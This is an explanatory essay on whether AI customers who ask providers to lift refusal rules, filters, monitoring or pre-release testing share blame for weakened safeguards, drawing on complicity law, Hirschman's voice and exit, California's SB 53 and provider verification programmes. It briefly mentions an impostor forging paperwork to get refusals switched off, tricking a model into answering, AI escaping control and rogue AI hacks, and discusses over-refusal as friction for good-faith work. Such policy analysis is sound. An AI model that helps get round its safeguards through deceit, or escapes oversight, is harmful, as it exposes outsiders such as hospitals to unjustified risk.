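# Soliciting a safeguard exception versus contributing to aggregate market demand

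## Two ways a buyer can weaken a safeguard

Companies that develop AI models sell access to them under limits, such as usage rules, requests the models refuse, and tests required before release. Some customers solicit a safeguard exception, which means they ask the company to lift one of these limits for them or to release a model sooner than planned. Far more customers make no request and buy whichever product suits them, but their separate choices add up to aggregate demand, which can also press the company to loosen its limits or release early. If the company gives way when it should not have, it carries blame of its own. Whether the customer who asked deserves more blame than the customers who only bought is a question about complicity, which criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long studied, mostly in cases of theft and murder.

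Suppose two buyers use the same model, which refuses to write working code that exploits a security flaw. The first is a firm that is one of the larger accounts of the provider (the company that develops the model and sells access to it). The refusals annoy the firm's engineers, so the firm asks the provider to switch off the refusal rule for its account. The second buyer is one of a million subscribers and pays twenty dollars a month. She has never heard of the rule, but she knows that the model refuses some of her questions and that a competitor's model refuses fewer, so she switches to the competitor. The provider turns the rule off for the firm and, some months later, relaxes it for everyone because too many subscribers have left. The firm is a soliciting buyer and the subscriber is an ordinary buyer, and both played some part in weakening the rule.

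### What a safeguard is, and how a provider drops one

A safeguard is any limit on a model's use or release. Some safeguards are only written rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a list of forbidden uses. Its *Usage Policy* also allows it to sign contracts with certain government customers that fit the restrictions to each customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Other safeguards are software. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its Azure cloud service, runs filters that block harmful content and a system that monitors for signs of misuse. Providers also train models to refuse some requests, and they may hold a new model back until it has been tested for dangerous abilities.

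How a provider drops a safeguard depends on the type of safeguard. It can waive a usage rule by signing an agreement. It can also remove a filter from one customer's account and leave it on for everyone else, and Microsoft's *Limited access* sets out a procedure for this. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off or to change the abuse monitoring, and only those with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme can apply. In *Abuse monitoring*, Microsoft warns that detection of abuse may be less accurate when no human reviews the flagged material.

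It is harder for a provider to remove a trained refusal for a single buyer, so it may keep a second version of the model instead. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra, Anthropic offered two versions of one underlying model in the autumn of 2026. Fable 5.1 was the general product, while Mythos 5.1 had different safeguards and was restricted to trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work.

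A safeguard exception is a decision to lift or weaken a safeguard for one buyer or a class of buyers. Such an exception is not inherently wrong. For example, a security team that defends a hospital's network may have good reason to want code that the model declines to write.

Bringing a release forward is different because it usually affects other customers too, not only the buyer who asked. Suppose the provider has set aside eight weeks to test how far a new model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, but a buyer wants the model in four weeks for its own product launch. If the provider cuts the tests short, every customer gets the less tested model, unless the provider gives only that buyer early access.

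### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the two routes of influence their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm or an organisation they depend on gets worse. Voice is telling the seller what you want, as the firm did, and exit is taking your business elsewhere, as the subscriber did.

Hirschman thought exit was powerful but blunt. Most people who leave have no interest in improving what they leave behind, and managers learn from the departures that something is wrong but not what. In the example, the firm named the rule it wanted removed, while the provider saw the subscriber's cancellation only as part of a monthly count that included people who left over price or speed. Even a large customer's exit can be hard to interpret. According to Sacra's profile, Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending on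 models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that market with a legal product. On a revenue chart, this would look the same as a customer leaving over refusals. A provider that loosens its safeguards in response to exit therefore has to decide for itself why customers left, whereas a customer who writes a letter has already said what it wants changed.

A threat to leave doesn't fit neatly into this pair because it combines voice and exit. A customer who says "switch it off or we go to your competitor" is making a request backed by the possible loss of its business. The strength of that threat varies enormously with how much the customer spends. Citing Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November 2026, Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller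 customers brought in the remaining 26%. The average large customer was therefore worth roughly $2.2 million, while the average small one was worth $230 and would have only that much revenue behind a threat to leave. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. A government can back a demand with more than its spending. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused its demand to allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and the designation was still before the courts in October 2026.

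Hirschman was interested in voice and exit as ways of getting a failing firm to recover, and in that setting a customer who complains helps everyone. The deeper mismatch is that a safeguard often exists to protect people outside the sale. A firm may experience the rule against writing attack code as a defect in the product, but the rule protects, among others, a hospital whose systems the code might open and which has no say in the contract between the firm and the provider. The usual presumption in favour of customers who speak up therefore shouldn't be extended to safeguards without a separate argument.

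Anthropic once had a blanket rule on political content, and users told the company that it also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* narrowed the rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns. Many users had raised the problem, so large customers are not the only ones who can push for changes to a safeguard. The change was arguably an improvement.

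Still, a complaint from many users differs from a private arrangement, which providers do not offer to everyone. In the Microsoft support forum post *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) described applying to have overly strict filters removed completely and being refused.

Market structure also matters. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) presents a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain to a seller instead of leaving when a few sellers dominate, and tests it on tweets to major US airlines. Airline passengers on Twitter are very different from corporate buyers with account managers. But few companies sell the most capable AI models, so if the finding carries over at all, buyers of those models would probably ask for safeguard exceptions often.

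Hirschman's categories of exit and voice also leave out arrival. When the subscriber switches to another provider, that provider earns twenty dollars a month more because it refuses less. Aggregate demand includes these arrivals and the people who stay because the product already suits them, as well as the departures.

### Principals, accessories and customers

Lawyers have terms for people who are involved in someone else's wrong, and a burglary can illustrate most of them. A grocer climbs through the upstairs window of a rival's office at night, steals the account books and uses them to undercut the rival's prices. The grocer is the principal, the person who commits the wrong.

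A wholesaler with a grudge against the rival had paid the grocer to commit the burglary. This is inducement, which English lawyers also call procuring, because the wholesaler gave the grocer a reason that led to the burglary. If the grocer had refused the money, there would have been no burglary and no inducement, but there would still have been solicitation, which is asking or encouraging someone to commit a wrong. Solicitation can be an offence even when the other person says no. A neighbour lent the ladder and knew what it was for, which is aiding. Since the burglary went ahead, the wholesaler and the neighbour are both accessories, people who answer for a principal's wrong because they induced, encouraged or assisted it. (American lawyers more often say "accomplice".) The rules that make them answerable are called accessorial liability.

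The grocer's customers come because the bread is cheap. The grocer wanted the books in the hope of winning their business, so in a loose sense the burglary was done for their money. But none of them is an accessory, and ordinarily this is true even of a customer who has heard the rumours and keeps buying bread. Knowingly buying the stolen goods themselves would be a separate offence.

A provider that wrongly weakens a safeguard is like the grocer. The firm that wrote the letter is roughly like the wholesaler, particularly if it offered a bigger contract in return. The subscriber is like a customer in the queue for bread, and a buyer that sent its own engineers to help remove a filter would be like the person who lent the ladder.

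The conventional reason for calling the wholesaler an accessory, rather than a second burglar, is that the principal acts freely. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, finds this reason in an influential 1985 article by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish and explains it with a stolen wallet. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits theft, because the drone does nothing voluntarily. If Alice pays Peter to take the wallet, Peter's voluntary act comes between her payment and Violet's loss. On the conventional view, Peter then commits the theft, and Alice is guilty through his act. A provider is in Peter's position, since it can refuse the request in the firm's letter and can also keep its rule when subscribers leave, though it would lose revenue.

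Capps argues, against the conventional view, that a person can be guilty only for an exercise of her own agency, so if Alice is guilty of theft, it is because she committed theft. Most lawyers disagree, but his starting point has some appeal for a question about blame. The firm is responsible for its own letter, regardless of what the provider is responsible for.

### Blame, cause and liability

Culpability is how much blame a person deserves. Causal responsibility is what their act contributed to the outcome, and legal liability is what a court could make them pay or suffer for it. These often go together, but not always. A neighbour who lent the ladder believing the grocer would use it to clean the gutters helped cause the burglary but deserves no blame. A wholesaler whose offer the grocer turned down deserves a lot of blame, even though the offer caused no burglary.

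Criminal courts routinely separate culpability from liability. They generally find the principal and the accomplice guilty of the same crime, as Capps explains, and consider differences in culpability at sentencing, where sometimes the principal and sometimes the accomplice is judged more culpable.

The role of causation is less settled. Among the scholars Capps surveys, Christopher Kutz holds that someone can be guilty as an accomplice without causally contributing to the crime. Joshua Dressler finds it "jaw-dropping" that less than a major contribution should be enough when the offence is serious. American states also disagree about whether an accomplice must have wanted the crime or need only have known she was helping it.

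Even so, lawyers have names for what the wholesaler did and for lending the ladder, but none for buying bread, which seems to suggest that the firm is more culpable than the subscriber. The question is whether the reasons behind those legal categories apply to buyers of AI as well as to burglars.

The legal categories do not settle the question, because buyers are seldom legally liable for a provider's safety choices. A provider that relaxes its own rule usually commits no crime or civil wrong, so the buyer cannot be an accessory to one. Microsoft even provides a form for requesting such changes. The law is useful here only for the reasons judges and legislators had for singling out people who ask others to commit a wrong. Those people typically want the wrong done, and they suggest it to someone who might not otherwise have done it. Neither may be true of a buyer. The firm may want faster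 work and not care how the provider delivers it. The provider may already have been planning to drop the rule, and a million subscribers who asked for nothing may have done more to prompt that plan than the buyer's letter did.

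## When granting an exception is a wrong at all

The firm that asked a provider to switch off a refusal rule induced a wrong only if the provider was wrong to switch it off. An accessory's guilt works the same way in law. Lawyers call it derivative, meaning that it depends on what the principal did. If the wholesaler had paid the grocer to repaint his own shop front, neither of them would have done anything wrong.

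### Guilt that depends on someone else's act

According to Capps in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, every American jurisdiction treats accomplices this way, though less strictly than the old common law did. Many states now consider the accomplice's own state of mind and defences. If a buyer threatened a provider's staff until they lifted a safeguard, the provider might have an excuse, but the buyer could not rely on it. No state judges the accomplice by her own conduct alone. Capps thinks they all should, partly because of cases like that of a gang member who joined a shouting match and became guilty of murder when another member unexpectedly drew a gun.

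The legal philosopher John Gardner keeps the distinction between principals and accomplices. In his account, accomplices make their difference to the world through principals, and their wrong is a secondary one of contributing to what the principal does, so it still requires a primary wrong (Gardner 2007, *Complicity and Causality*). On Capps's view, the firm's letter must be judged as an act of its own, but if the risk it led to was reasonable to run, it is hard to see what was bad about the letter. On both views, we need to know whether the provider should have lifted the safeguard.

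Deceit is an exception, because a buyer who lies does wrong even if the provider is innocent. Suppose a criminal poses as a hospital's security team, forges the paperwork and persuades the provider to switch off the refusals. The provider checked carefully and did nothing wrong, but the impostor clearly did. Criminal lawyers would call the provider an innocent agent, closer to Peter's drone than to Peter, and would treat the impostor as the principal.

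### Risk and broken promises

An exception is most plainly wrong when it puts other people at a risk the provider could not justify to them. With the refusal rule off, an employee with a grudge, or a thief with an employee's password, could get working attack code from the firm's account. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how likely the misuse is, how bad it would be, what good the exception does and which other safeguards remain. An exception is not wrong just because it carries some risk, since almost every use of a capable model does.

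A provider can also do wrong by breaking its word. Gardner points out that only the person who made a promise can keep it, but that other people may have just as much reason to care whether she does. He sympathizes with that view. If he is right, a buyer can't dismiss a provider's safety commitments as a matter between the provider and the public.

Whether an exception breaks a commitment, however, depends on exactly what the provider promised. Some published rules allow exceptions. Anthropic can use its clause on government contracts only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the remaining safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms. Such a contract complies with the policy as long as that judgement is honest. An unconditional commitment to finish certain tests before release allows no exceptions, so a provider that skips those tests for a customer has broken it.

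### Laws that hold a provider to its own framework

Some of these commitments gained legal force on January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The governor had signed it on September 29, 2025. A briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and comply with it. A company that departs from its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney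 general can sue for the penalty.

The company decides what goes into the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies check their claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) states that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A provider that wants to grant an exception can therefore weaken the framework, explain why, and comply with the weaker text. A buyer who persuades it to do this has not induced a breach of SB 53, even if the change is reckless.

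The law is also narrow. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The firm whose engineers tell a model to write attack code probably falls outside this definition, because people are directing the work. The buyer who wants a provider to cut short its tests of unaided cyberattacks is much closer to what the legislators had in mind. Even some incidents in which AI models act on their own fall outside the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports one such case, a hack involving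 OpenAI.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a provider and a federal government entity, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A federal agency can therefore obtain a contract term that would make the provider violate the law if a bank obtained it. If granting an exception were wrong only because it broke the law, granting the agency's request would not be wrong, since the resulting contract would displace the law. That seems a good reason not to rest the moral question on the statute.

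The penalty is also not large compared with the revenue at stake. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress. The final maximum of $1 million is less than half the annual revenue Anthropic gets from its average large customer.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York law will require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, starting on January 1, 2027. A provider that departs from its framework in December 2026 therefore does not violate the law.

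The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to writing a framework, implementing it, explaining any changes and sending updated versions to the EU's AI Office. It also commits to proceeding with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, which is more than California requires. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Departing from the framework is therefore not an offence in itself, but it weakens the company's claim to comply with the Act.

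All of this may change. Moses notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws and that the state's governor has asked officials for recommendations on mandatory independent checks.

A published framework is useful evidence even where no court will enforce it, because the provider wrote it before any particular buyer had offered money. If the provider departs from the framework for a buyer, it is reasonable to ask what it has learned about the risk since then. If it has learned only how much the buyer will pay, the exception is probably wrong, even if the statute allows it.

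### How a buyer applies for an exception

Providers have made it routine to request exceptions to some safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's shift from restricting what its models can do in cybersecurity towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The terms of a similar programme at Anthropic show how much a provider can find out before granting an exception.

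Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for paying customers whose security work the company's filters block. An individual can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, which covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a security flaw is real. The applicant must show a government photo ID, describe her work and accept the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

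Red Team Access goes further, covering the development of attack tools and breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can have it. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also give some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized Access, the next tier up, is for teams that test systems like power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

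After approval, the safeguards block fewer requests, but the usage policy still applies in full. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. An organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people, and it needs separate approval before it uses any tier to serve its own customers. Anthropic normally retains data from the programme to look for misuse, although some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

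An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, also from October 2026, gave as one reason for turning down applicants that an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because this raises the risk that the capabilities will be passed to someone else or used for another purpose.

The Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for defensive work, and the Red tier, open only to organisations, is for advanced work such as authorised attacks. Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI warns that meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. It also tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. Successful applicants get fewer refusals on certain models, but the setting is off by default. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2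 Sol, Blue users keep the standard safeguards. Users may not pass their access on to customers, and other safeguards still apply.

The commercial relationship counts for more at Microsoft, which takes applications only from managed customers and eligible programmes. *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems* (Bell, 2026) reports that Microsoft refused an application, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason and adding that it was not accepting applications for managed status. The condition could be a rough check on trustworthiness, since Microsoft may well know its managed customers better, but it doesn't distinguish a careful small company from a careless one. Microsoft handles changes to abuse monitoring on a separate form, and may have stricter criteria for turning it off for some advanced models.

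Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early set of contract exceptions that let selected government agencies use the company's models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in place, and the exceptions applied only to models at level 2 on the company's AI safety level scale. The current usage policy is more general and lists no evidence that an agency must supply.

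A buyer who uses one of these channels honestly is hard to fault. The provider invited the request, chose the evidence it wanted and usually kept some monitoring. If it approves someone it should have refused, most of the blame seems to lie with its procedure.

### Can the provider waive its own rule?

A buyer who asks outside any formal channel has a similar defence. The provider made the rule and so may waive it, much as a library may extend a loan. The rule may also be blocking a use it wasn't meant to block. A buyer who asks openly, unlike one who tricks the model into answering, leaves the provider free to weigh the reasons and refuse.

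Providers acknowledge that mistaken refusals are a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in her code. She may want to repair the code or attack a system that runs it, and her request would read the same either way. OpenAI concedes that restrictions have therefore created "friction for good-faith work". Anthropic likewise accepts in its usage policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it warns that even approved users may find permitted work blocked.

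A rule against ever asking for an exception would make safeguards worse. The buyer is often the only person who knows that a refusal was a mistake, and if she cancels without saying so, the provider sees only another cancellation. Refusals can also harm the people they are meant to protect. If a hospital's security team cannot confirm that a flaw is real, for example, the flaw may go unfixed.

The waiver argument is weaker. A waiver is normally valid because the person giving up a protection is the person it protects. The library can extend the loan because it owns the book. A landlord can forgive a late fee for the same reason, but he can't wedge open the fire doors for one tenant and justify it to the others by saying that he installed them. Some AI safeguards are like the late fee. A ban on reselling access, for instance, at least partly protects the provider's business, and the provider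 can waive that protection. The rule against writing attack code is more like the fire doors, because it protects other people who never agreed to the waiver.

This reply goes too far if it treats their agreement as necessary. The hospital never agreed to the sale of the model, or to where the provider set its refusals. If missing consent were enough to make a decision wrong, every release of a capable model would be wrong, and so would an exception for the hospital's own security team if it posed the slightest risk to anyone outside the hospital. The reply does establish that writing the rule does not entitle the provider to drop it for any reason it likes. The provider needs a reason that takes the outsiders' safety into account. Faster repair of security flaws could be such a reason, but the annoyance of the firm's engineers and the size of its account could not.

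The buyer's openness helps for the same reason, but only to the extent that an honest account of the work and its precautions helps the provider judge the risk. A bigger contract gives the provider a motive to agree but does nothing for the hospital. The provider's ability to refuse does not distinguish this case from the grocer's, since the grocer could also have refused the wholesaler.

### When a request aims at a wrong

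A request aims at a wrong if granting it as the buyer framed it would expose outsiders to a risk the provider could not justify to them, or would break a law or a commitment that others rely on. The buyer's framing matters because the provider may grant something milder than the buyer wanted. The buyer's stated reason also helps in judging the request, because evidence that the safeguard is mistaken in this case bears on whether the exception is safe, while a deadline or a lost sale explains only why the buyer wants it.

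A security researcher asks for working attack code to test a hospital's network. She has the hospital's written permission, proves who she is, and accepts monitoring. The hospital bears most of the risk and wants the test done. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, does not prohibit lawful security research that the system's owner has authorised. The provider does nothing wrong by agreeing, so she is not an accessory to a wrong. This might change if she also wanted the monitoring turned off because she found it intrusive, since the provider would need it to notice that someone had stolen her login.

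The case is different for the buyer who wants the eight weeks of cyberattack tests cut to four to suit its product launch. An engineer can look at a mistaken refusal and see that the request was harmless, but nobody yet knows what an unfinished test would have found. The buyer has no evidence that the remaining four weeks are unnecessary, and its launch date is not evidence about the model. If the provider agrees and releases the model to everyone, people who have never heard of the buyer bear the risk.

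If the provider is subject to SB 53 and its framework requires those tests before release, cutting them short also breaks the law. The provider could avoid the breach by rewriting the framework first, but the model would be just as untested. The buyer could instead have asked whether more staff or computing power would let the provider finish the same tests in four weeks. The buyer would then be acting from the same impatience, but not asking for anything wrong.

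## What counts as soliciting

The criminal offence requires a message in which the sender asks another person for specific conduct, so a buyer who complains that a model refuses too much has not necessarily solicited anything. The firm made such a request in its letter, where it named the rule and the account. The subscriber also sent a message to a provider when she cancelled, but she asked only to end her subscription.

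Weakening a safeguard is seldom a crime, but suppose, to see where the criminal rules would draw the line, that it were one.

### Asking for a crime

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, covers solicitation in section 5.02. The section applies to anyone who, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime, "commands, encourages or requests another person to engage in specific conduct" that would be that crime (quoted in a Lumen Learning criminal law course). If the other person commits the crime, the person who solicited it is also liable for it as an accomplice under section 2.06.

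Before the Code, most states punished only requests for particular crimes, such as murder and prostitution. Most now have a general solicitation statute, according to the treatise chapter *§ 28.01 General Principles*.

The word "specific" narrows the offence considerably. The official commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Solicitation*, a statute that follows the Code closely, explains why the word is there. People make innocent remarks that a suspicious listener could take as an invitation to pay a bribe, and political agitators talk in general terms about the need for violence. Neither group has asked anyone for conduct that the law defines as an offence. A customer who says in a survey that the model is preachy is in much the same position, even if she would like it never to refuse.

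In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2007 abolished the offence of incitement and created three new ones. Section 44 covers a person who does an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Section 45 requires only that the person believe the offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 extends this to a person who believes that one of several offences will be committed but does not know which.

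Section 65 also counts threats and other pressure as encouragement, so an AI buyer who says "switch it off or we go to your competitor" has encouraged the provider just as surely as one who asks politely. Section 47 includes encouraging someone to fail to act, so it would cover a buyer who encourages the provider to skip a test. Under section 66, the law would treat the firm as having written the letter even if it got a consultant to write it.

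Section 45 could even reach some ordinary buyers, since it doesn't require a request. Suppose the subscriber believes that the competitor will go on weakening its safeguards and that her twenty dollars will encourage it. She could reply that one payment among millions is not capable of encouraging anybody. She could also rely on section 50, which protects people who prove that they acted reasonably, given the seriousness of the expected offence and their claimed purpose. But unlike the survey respondent in Hawaii, she would need one of these defences. Much depends on whether knowing about a wrong is as bad as wanting it. The House of Commons Justice Committee criticised the drafting of these offences, calling them "tortuous" in its *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013).

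American federal judges have read similar words more narrowly. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the defendant had made nearly $2 million by falsely promising more than 450 noncitizens that they could become citizens through "adult adoption". When one man's visa was about to expire, Hansen advised him to stay. A federal law forbids people to encourage or induce a noncitizen to enter or live in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that the law violated the right to free speech because these words, in their everyday sense, would also make a criminal of a columnist who defended immigrants or a minister who welcomed them to church.

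The Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that the words have their criminal-law meaning instead, so they cover only purposeful solicitation or facilitation of specific acts the speaker knows to be unlawful. The columnist is not liable because she does not intend to bring about a particular unlawful act.

On this reading, an AI buyer who complains in a trade magazine about excessive refusals has not solicited anything, even if the provider's executives read the article and relax a rule. She would be soliciting if she emailed her account manager and asked for the rule to be switched off. The article may well influence the provider more than the email would, so solicitation can't be a measure of influence. Anyone who thinks buyers deserve blame in proportion to their effect on the provider will find the legal test odd.

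### A particular wrongdoer and a particular wrong

The clearest line between a request and diffuse market pressure comes from *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988), a House of Lords case about tape recorders. Amstrad made machines that people used at home to copy records. A copy cost less than £1, and the original cost £5 or £10. Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, said there were two infringing copies for every authorised one. The record industry wanted to hold Amstrad responsible for its customers' copying.

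CBS Songs lost its copyright case against Amstrad. Lord Templeman accepted that a person who procures a breach of copyright by "inducement, incitement or persuasion" is liable along with the person who commits it. But he held that, generally, the persuasion must be directed at an individual infringer and must identifiably procure a particular infringement. Amstrad had advertised to the public, and each customer decided alone what to copy.

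Without a request, knowledge was not enough for liability. In an earlier round of the dispute, *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, the Court of Appeal had rejected the argument that Amstrad was a joint wrongdoer because it knew what buyers would do with its machines. A later High Court decision, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and Another v Newzbin Ltd*, likewise distinguished procuring an infringement from assisting one, even knowingly. English civil law is therefore narrower on this point than section 45.

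Amstrad was the seller, but the test also applies to buyers. The firm that wants the refusal rule switched off has written to one provider about one rule. If the provider complies, anyone who reads the correspondence can identify both the wrongdoer and the wrong. The subscriber also deals with an identifiable company, but her cancellation named no rule, so she differs from the firm mainly on the second part of the test, whether the wrong can be identified.

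A person can also be liable in English law without persuading anyone, by taking part in a shared plan. The UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024) requires the parties to have connected intentions that each understands the other to have. This takes some communication between them, though not necessarily in words. The judgment uses David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat in time without ever having agreed to. It also repeats an older distinction between concerted action to a common end and "independent action to a similar end".

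A million subscribers who switch to less restrictive models act independently toward a similar end. Their choices may add up to enormous pressure, but they have no plan with one another or with the provider, so they can't be held responsible for the joint result as participants in a shared plan.

The requirement of a particular wrong would be easy to evade if the buyer had to state the wrong explicitly. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Jones* (2010), a Blackpool shopkeeper sold growing equipment to an undercover police officer posing as a novice who hoped to grow cannabis. The shopkeeper displayed a notice about the law and insisted on talking only about tomatoes, then gave detailed advice. The judges agreed that offering goods which customers could use illegally is not incitement. But they held that the jury was entitled to find that the tomatoes were a pretence and that the advice encouraged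 a crime. The judgment lists suggestion, gesture, argument and goading among the forms incitement can take.

A corporate buyer can solicit an exception without explicitly asking for one. Suppose a firm has complained about the provider's refusal rule for months, and its director then tells the account manager that she hopes the provider will "show some flexibility" before the contract comes up for renewal. This is a request because the account manager would understand what she meant, even though a stranger would not.

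### Refusing to deal

The rules on breach of contract suit AI buyers better in one respect, because they were developed for people who do business with each other and are free to stop. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), Lumley, a London theatre manager, sued his rival Gye for luring away the opera singer Johanna Wagner, who had promised to sing only for Lumley. The court accepted that a person who knowingly procures a breach of contract can be liable for it. As the UK Supreme Court recounts, Lumley then lost at trial because the jury found that Gye had not known that Wagner had no right to leave. English judges apply the same principle to inducing a breach of contract and to inducing a tort such as copyright infringement. According to a passage in 33 Bedford Row's *Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract (Collatory Case)*, the question in both situations is whether the encouragement, threat or persuasion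 was sufficiently connected with the wrong.

The American rule is in section 766 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. A person is liable if he intentionally and improperly induces or otherwise causes someone to break a contract with a third person. The section's comments include a discussion of what counts as inducing that is useful for buyers.

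Suppose an AI provider's contract with an independent laboratory promises the laboratory eight weeks with each new model before release. A bank wants the next model in four weeks. The bank is free to take its business elsewhere for any reason or none. According to the comments, this is true even if the bank leaves because of the laboratory's contract and says so when the provider asks. If the provider then cuts the laboratory's time to win the bank back, the bank has not induced the breach. The bank would have induced it by writing that the provider must end the arrangement within ten days or never expect another order, because it would then have been using its refusal to deal to pressure the provider.

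One can object that the two banks hardly differ. The provider learns the same fact from each and stands to lose the same account, and the public gets the same half-tested model. Even by the comments' own account, the two situations can be hard to tell apart in practice.

Still, the distinction seems sound. The first bank acted on its own preference and left the provider to decide what to do, and it may have been content with its new supplier. The second bank proposed the breach and offered its business in return. But a clever buyer can imitate the first bank. If it cancels expecting a worried call from the provider, and has its answer ready, it is also using its departure to press for the breach, though less openly.

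The comments also separate inducing a breach from dealing with someone who is going to commit one anyway. If a seller has promised goods to one customer and offers them to another, the second customer does not induce a breach merely by accepting, even if he knows about the promise. So if the provider has already decided to cut the laboratory's time and is advertising early access, a customer who signs up has not induced the cut, even if she knows about it, though her conduct may be open to criticism on other grounds. A customer who asked for early access before anyone had offered it might have induced the cut.

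Most safety commitments are not contracts, so section 766 would usually not apply to a buyer who asked a provider to depart from its own published framework. The reasoning behind the rule is still relevant, though. The rule leaves people free to choose whom they deal with, but holds them responsible when they use that freedom to make someone else break a commitment.

### Is an order a request?

Every buyer asks a seller to do something. If it is wrong for the seller to do it, then on a literal reading of the Model Penal Code each buyer has requested specific wrongful conduct, and it becomes hard to distinguish buyers who solicit wrongdoing from ordinary buyers.

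The best-known American case on this problem is the Supreme Court's *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009). As Courthouse News reported, Salman Khade Abuelhawa twice arranged by phone to buy a gram of cocaine while the FBI listened to the dealer's calls. Buying for personal use was a misdemeanor, but selling was a felony, and so was using a phone to "facilitate" a drug felony. Prosecutors argued that Abuelhawa had facilitated the dealer's sales, and a jury convicted him of six felonies.

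The justices unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Souter reasoned that the word "sale" already includes the buyer's part, so it would be odd to say that the buyer facilitates it. Marquette University Law School's *It Takes Two to Tango* places the decision in a longer tradition. Courts did not treat speakeasy patrons as accomplices to illegal alcohol sales, and the Model Penal Code exempts conduct that is "inevitably incident" to an offence. Congress had also chosen to punish drug buyers less severely than sellers, and the prosecutors' reading would have undone that choice whenever a buyer used a phone.

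Being exempt does not necessarily make a buyer innocent. At the Abuelhawa hearing, Justice Kennedy imagined a woman who phones a dealer to say that her boyfriend needs drugs. She seemed to him clearly guilty of facilitating the sale, though no more culpable than the boyfriend, who would be exempt. Abuelhawa's lawyer replied that if the statute covered her, it was because she was not the buyer. Justice Alito asked about a buyer who gives the dealer information that makes the dealer less likely to be caught. The lawyer thought the exemption should cover whatever is normally part of buying.

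In *Regina (O) v Coventry Magistrates Court* (2004), the English High Court allowed a charge of inciting the distribution of indecent images of children to proceed against a customer of a website. The court decided only that there was a case to answer.

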